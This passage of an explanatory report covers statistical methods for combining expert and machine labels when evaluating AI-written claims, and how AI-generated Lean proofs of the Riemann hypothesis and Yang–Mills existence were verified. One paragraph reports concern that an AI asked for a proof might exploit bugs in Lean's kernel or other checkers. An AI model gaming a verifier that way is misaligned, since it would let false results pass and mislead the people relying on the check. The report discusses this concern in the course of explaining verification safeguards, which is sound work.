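Experts working alone would need about 370 labels to do as well.

Suppose the experts accept 78% of their 200 claims. The machine accepts 77% of the same claims but 80% of all 10,000. The estimate is 78 + 0.69 × (80 − 77), or about 80.1%.

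The choice of weight makes a fairly small difference in this example, where setting it to 1 would give a standard error of 2.2 points. But when the machine labels are poor, a weight of 1 can make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone. The best weight never does this, although in practice researchers have to estimate it from the same expert labels.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, does much worse on this example. It uses the expert labels to estimate how often the machine accepts true claims and rejects false ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true share from the machine's average. With the formula given by Chen, Lu and colleagues, its standard error is about 3.0 points, which is larger than that from using the expert labels alone. They prove that this estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

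### The factor-of-two bound

Even with unlimited machine labels, the method can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²). In the example this factor is 1.9, so with a million machine labels, the 200 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as 380 expert labels would alone.

In a paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", Dorner and colleagues prove that when experts label a random sample, no other unbiased method can beat this limit without using more information about the individual claims. They also show that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is itself right. In that case, the estimate is at most as precise as one from twice as many expert labels alone.

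For example, suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a judge makes 100 mistakes in labeling them. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 false claims and wrongly rejects 100 true ones. Half the claims it rejects are then true, and the gain is a factor of 1.8. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the gain is only 1.25.

The bound doesn't apply to the 200-label example, because the machine is right 90% of the time and the system only 80%. The machine makes half as many mistakes as the system, so the researchers' more general bound allows a factor of up to 4. The factor in the example is still below 2 because the machine's errors are balanced.

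A judge can become useless without getting any worse, because the systems it evaluates improve. The table below keeps the machine from the example, with 90% agreement and balanced errors, and changes only the system's true precision:

| True precision | Correlation | 200 expert labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 536 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 373 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 248 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 201 |

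In the last row, the machine accepts every false claim and rejects a few true ones. Its 90% agreement is lower than the 95% that a program would reach by accepting every claim.

This is a problem for evaluating the strongest models, which are often better than any available judge. The same limit applies to cheap human labels. If non-specialists judge a report's claims correctly less often than the claims are correct, even a large number of their labels can at most double the value of the specialists' labels.

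This bound can be avoided in some cases. Checking a claim may be much easier than writing a correct one, for instance when the checker only has to decide whether a supplied passage supports it. Developers may also have enough data to train a specialised checker. And people still need to evaluate weaker, cheaper models, for which a strong judge can help more.

### How much it saves on real data

In practice, the savings are usually smaller than the bound allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. The gain stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers increased the gain, but it still stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, the gain in effective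 sample size rarely exceeded 50%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured how many human labels can be saved in machine translation, where people and automatic metrics score the same translations. To compare two systems, they applied the estimator to the difference between the systems' scores on each passage. The share of human labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores.

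They report this figure for 25 to 35 metrics on each dataset. On the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best metric for each dataset saved between 9% and 19% of the human labels. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best metric was picked using the same data. BLEU, a much older metric that counts matching words and phrases, saved less than 2% on the datasets of translations from English.

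The savings are so low partly because differences between systems are harder to predict than individual scores. A metric may correctly give low scores to translations of a difficult passage, but this doesn't help if both systems translate it equally badly. Comparing systems on the same passages was still the better design, because it removes much of the variation in the human scores. A benchmark of scientific reports could similarly give each system the same questions and compare the precision of their answers question by question.

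The correction is worthwhile even when it saves little expert labeling. With one LLM-based metric, Gao and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals based only on the machine's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based only on human scores.

None of these tests involved long scientific reports, but Huang and colleagues' published scores for the checkers in DeepFact allow a rough estimate of the savings. The table shows the squared correlation between machine and expert labels implied by these scores, which is the share of expert labels each checker could save if machine labels were unlimited. About 61% of the DeepFact test claims were supported. The last column assumes a more accurate report on which the checker accepts the same share of supported claims,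 and the same share of unsupported claims, as in the DeepFact test.

| Checker | Accuracy in DeepFact | Labels saved, 61% supported | Labels saved, 90% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 13% | 14% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 43% | 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 53% | 36% |

Even the best of these checkers would leave experts with nearly two thirds of the work on a report that was 90% correct.

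### Choosing which claims the experts label

Experts could save more by concentrating on claims that the machine probably got wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to do this without introducing bias. Each claim gets its own probability *π* of going to an expert. If the claim is not chosen, the machine's label stands. If it is chosen, its value becomes:

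machine label + (expert label − machine label) / *π*

Dividing by *π* makes up for the claims that experts did not check. If the machine accepts a false claim that has a 10% chance of going to an expert, the correction is −10 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so on average it is −1, which cancels the machine's error of +1.

Every claim must have some chance of being sent to an expert, but the DeepMind routing rule never sent high-confidence sentences. The best probability of sending a claim is proportional to the square root of the machine's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold above which experts label every claim. For example, if two claims are below the threshold and the machine has a 36% chance of getting one wrong and a 4% chance of getting the other wrong, the first should be sent to an expert three times as often.

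Evaluators can also use the method to calculate how many claims the experts should label, given the cost of each kind of label. This is useful because good machine labels can be expensive. In the 200-label example, the 10,000 machine labels replace about 173 extra expert labels, which would cost about $2,160 at $12.50 each. At DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 per claim, the machine labels would cost $11,600, so it would be far cheaper to pay the experts for the extra labels.

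If experts label claims at a single fixed rate and *λ* is 1, the best rate is:

√((machine cost / expert cost) × *D* / (*V* − *D*))

*D* is the average squared difference between the machine's and the experts' labels, here 0.10, and *V* is the variance of the expert labels, here 0.16. At $1.16 per machine label, experts should label 39% of the claims, and the evaluation costs only about 5% less than an equally precise one by experts alone. If a machine label cost one cent, experts should label about 4% of the claims, and the saving would be 35%.

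Angelopoulos and colleagues report their largest savings on a task with no human labels. They estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, using a small model as the cheap rater and repeated Gemini judgments as the expensive one. The active method needed about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone. But the small model was trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, and predicting a specialist's verdict on a new scientific claim is probably much harder.

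They also tested the method on answers that people had labelled as correct and supported by a document. Combining machine and human labels helped, but choosing claims actively was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The machine's estimates of its own uncertainty did not vary much and were often wrong. Active choice would often have done much better with perfect knowledge of the machine's errors.

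Another problem is that the best probabilities depend on error rates that nobody knows at the start. The researchers sometimes estimated these rates by having the expensive rater label the first 200 items, but for specialist claims, 200 labels might be the entire budget. Someone adding a new system to an existing benchmark could reuse error rates from earlier systems, which worked well in the GPT-4 comparison.

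### Planning a study

A benchmark builder needs to know how many expert labels to pay for before the work begins, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for this. As a rule of thumb, using machine labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between machine and expert labels, so a squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number.

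Suppose an earlier version of a system had a factual precision of 80%, and its developers want to know whether a new version differs. They want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change with the usual 5% significance level. Using experts alone, they need about:

0.16 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.05)² ≈ 500 labels

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With the machine from the 200-label example and 10,000 claims that only the machine labels, the exact formula gives about 270 expert labels. At 25 minutes per label, the expert time falls from about 210 hours to 113.

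The developers have to guess the correlation beforehand. For yes-or-no labels, Chen, Guo and Li show how to calculate it from the expected share of supported claims and the machine's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. But these figures may come from easier text, and SAFE's errors on general questions were a poor guide to its errors in DeepFact. If the guess is too high, the corrected estimate will still be unbiased but less precise than planned.

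Very small samples cause a different problem, because the same few labels are used to estimate both the weight and the standard error. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with only 20 human labels, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of up to 12%. A permutation test, which compared the result with 1,000 versions made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, stayed close to 5%.

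### What the correction assumes

The expert-labelled claims must be a random sample, or each must have had a known chance of being chosen. When experts pick the claims they find most important, those chances are unknown. Skipping difficult claims causes the same problem. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 claims are easy, and the experts and the machine both accept 90% of them. The other 2,000 are hard, and the machine accepts 80% of them although only 40% are true. The true precision is 80%, and the machine's average is 88%. If the experts skip every hard claim, they will find no average error in the machine's labels. The estimate will be between 88% and 90%, depending on the weight, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

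The formulas for the standard error also assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, as in the Kosmos audit. For this method, the problem arises when the machine's errors cluster within reports, for example because it labels claims on a report's topic poorly. Suppose the 200 expert labels cover 20 claims from each of ten reports, and the corrections within a report have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error then rises from 2.1 points to about 3.5. The remedy is to sample many reports and calculate the standard error from differences between reports, not between claims.

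The method also treats the expert labels as the truth, although DeepFact's specialists missed at least a quarter of the planted errors when they worked alone. If *t* is the true share of supported claims and *e* is the experts' average error, the estimate is centred on *t* + *e*. The formula removes the machine's bias but not *e*, because it corrects the machine's labels only against the experts' labels.

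Suppose the true precision is 80%, and the experts accept 40% of the false claims and reject 5% of the true ones. They will accept 84% of all claims on average. With 200 expert labels alone, a typical 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89%, which includes the true precision. Adding machine labels that have a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' labels narrows the interval to 80.3–87.7%, so it no longer contains the true 80%. The narrower interval is more misleading because the method estimates the experts' acceptance rate more precisely without correcting their errors.

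A machine that shares the experts' mistakes will look more useful, because it agrees with them more often. In DeepFact's first audit round, however, the AI agent was right about more of the planted claims than the experts had been on their own. If the experts' first labels had been the standard, the correction would have pulled the agent's results towards the experts' less accurate ones.

A few hundred claims are few enough for experts to check carefully and then audit, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did. The figure of 25 minutes per claim includes their audits. In principle, researchers could also correct the experts the way the experts correct the machine, using an even smaller set of claims with settled verdicts. This set would have to be a random sample of ordinary claims from the reports; planted claims would not work, because researchers choose and alter them.

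## The computer-checked proofs of 2026: what remains for experts to check

Prediction-powered inference adjusts a machine's labels to match the experts' labels, so the experts' mistakes stay in the result. In mathematics, a program can check a very long text without relying on experts' verdicts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that it was correct.

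### How a proof checker works

The proof is written in Lean, a language for expressing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes such proofs as checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows what this involves. Write S(*n*) for the number after *n*, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Addition has two rules: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). The proof goes like this:

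1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2.
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
3. S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)), by the definition of 1.
4. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by the second rule.
5. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by the first rule.
6. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

A program can check this proof without any understanding of numbers, because it only has to test whether each line follows from the one before by a permitted rule. If the second line ended in S(2 + 2), the program would reject the proof, however convincing the rest looked.

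In Lean, every proof must pass a check by a fairly small program called the kernel. People writing longer proofs save work by citing theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Most of these come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors.

Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in a form computers can check. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

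### What a person still has to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem might appear in Lean as follows: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

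That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone corrects the theorem by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive, but accidentally also requires *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ, so *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ can never equal *c*ⁿ. The kernel would accept a very short proof that has almost nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

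A reader also has to check the definitions that a statement uses. This takes little time if Mathlib already contains them, since human experts have reviewed them. But one recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a proof in about 43 million lines of Lean. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of definitions that matter to the statement, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the unusual groups among them. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for mistakes that leave a group off the list, because they would make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is loose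 enough to include groups that don't belong.

Finally, experts need to check what the proof assumes. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows a beginner "proving" that 2 = 2 by writing "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for an unfinished step, and it would work equally well for 2 = 3. But Lean can also list every assumption behind a theorem, including any unfinished steps.

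People can easily skip these checks when a paper comes with Lean code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that it did.

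### The Riemann hypothesis in one day

The zeta function takes one complex number and returns another. The Riemann hypothesis is that whenever the function returns zero, the input has real part ½, apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's one-line version is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

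Someone who knows Lean can check the formal statement quickly. Natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) gives exactly the right exceptions. The condition that *s* is not 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, and Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so they could not have shaped it to make this proof easier.

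*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows how little of it a person has to read. Two files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 contain the proof. The main checks were as follows:

| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's definition | Correct |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built the whole library | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
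| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| What does it assume? | Lean listed the axioms behind the result | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers went through the proof | No errors |

The comparison in the third row guards against a theorem with the right name but the wrong statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. Without a check like this, somebody could have changed the definition of the zeta function to make the theorem easy to prove.

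The last row involves several checkers because any one of them may have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner had not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

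Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled and were accepted by Lean's kernel, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations (mostly definitions and theorems) on which the results depend and found no errors. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped with the checking as well as the proof. This matters little, because the results come from the checkers, which anyone can rerun on the published files.

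A specialist who spent 25 minutes on each of those declarations, as DeepFact's experts did on each claim, would need about 310 years of full-time work. On Sutherland's machines, nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three minutes.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines, rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Rubinstein's team compiled it, listed its axioms, and had Lean's kernel check all 794 files. They then ran a five-hour test in which a program compared the five statements with the originals and six kernels checked the proof. The new version had passed every check by the next day.

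These checks establish that the theorem is true, but they do not explain the proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright, and it relies on the Lean code for some steps. The guide is ordinary prose, so a mathematician, rather than Lean, has to check whether it describes the proof correctly.

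### What the Yang–Mills committee examined

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for the people involved, because everyone agreed on the statement and Mathlib already contained it. OpenAI's result on quantum Yang–Mills theory, announced on 26 October 2026, required much more work from them. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, on the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

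According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI asked outside experts to understand and verify the proof, explain it readably, trace the earlier work it used, and decide how to release it. The five-member Yang–Mills group included Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In early November the group was still withholding all the material. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the group planned to publish the Lean version first and leave the other 1,147 pages for later.

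*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's main findings. A computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but the experts had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. To do this, they compared the theorem's definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

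They found that the first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. As a simpler example, suppose someone claims to have found a prime number above a million, but the formal theorem is only that an odd number above a million exists. The proof is valid, and the number may well be prime, but the proof doesn't establish that. The committee wrote its own, stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. The construction was therefore sound, but nobody could have known this from the original theorem, even after the kernel had accepted every line.

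Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether each step is valid. Only people who know the literature can trace an idea to its source, and even they may overlook something.

The committee had finished checking this submission by 25 November, a month after the announcement, while checking the Riemann proof took a day. Much of the difference probably comes from the statement, although the committee also had to look into credit. On 25 November, it also released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked each item as unassessed.

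### Why there is no such checker for most science

The Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory makes mathematical sense, but not that it describes the strong force. Physicists rely on experiments to establish that. Most claims in a scientific report are likewise about the world.

Someone could define "lifespan" and "diet" in Lean and write the first half of the sentence "A diet containing 1% metformin shortened the lives of male mice, probably by causing kidney failure" as a theorem. To prove it, they would have to enter the age at which each mouse died, and Lean would treat those ages as assumptions. The Riemann proof needs only three assumptions, which mathematicians use all the time. A proof about mice would need new assumptions for every experiment, and a sceptical biologist would want to check those. If a technician had mixed up two cages, the kernel would still accept the proof.

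The second half of the sentence is harder, because it gives a cause. A proof that kidney failure killed the mice would need an assumption about how long they would have lived with healthy kidneys, which nobody observed. Lean could check the reasoning from that assumption to the conclusion, but a biologist would have to decide whether to accept the assumption.

Summaries of conflicting studies raise a further problem. Suppose someone entered two findings as assumptions, one that metformin lengthens the lives of mice and the other that it doesn't. In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything, including that 2 = 3. Assuming only that each study reported its result avoids the contradiction, but the proof then needs a rule for getting from the reports to a conclusion, such as giving larger studies more weight or leaving out badly run ones. Lean could check that the proof follows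 the rule, but specialists disagree about which rule to use.

Formal proof can still help with the mathematics inside a scientific argument. For example, Lean could check the theorem that limits how many expert labels a weak judge can replace, but it couldn't check whether the experts labelled the claims correctly.

The nearest counterpart to a computer-checked proof in empirical science is rerunning an analysis from the original data and code. If a report gives a correlation of 0.70, a computer can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. Kosmos could run code to get its numbers, which probably helps explain why its statements about data analysis were more accurate than its synthesis.

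However, rerunning the same code repeats its mistakes, such as Kosmos mixing up the values for some mice. A reproducible result can also mean little, which may be true of the link Kosmos reported between 12 genes and the return of prostate cancer.

Many claims in a deep research report also come from papers whose data and code are not public, so nobody else can rerun the analysis. Even with the data, a computer can only repeat the calculations. Someone has to feed metformin to new mice and wait two or three years to see whether they also die early.
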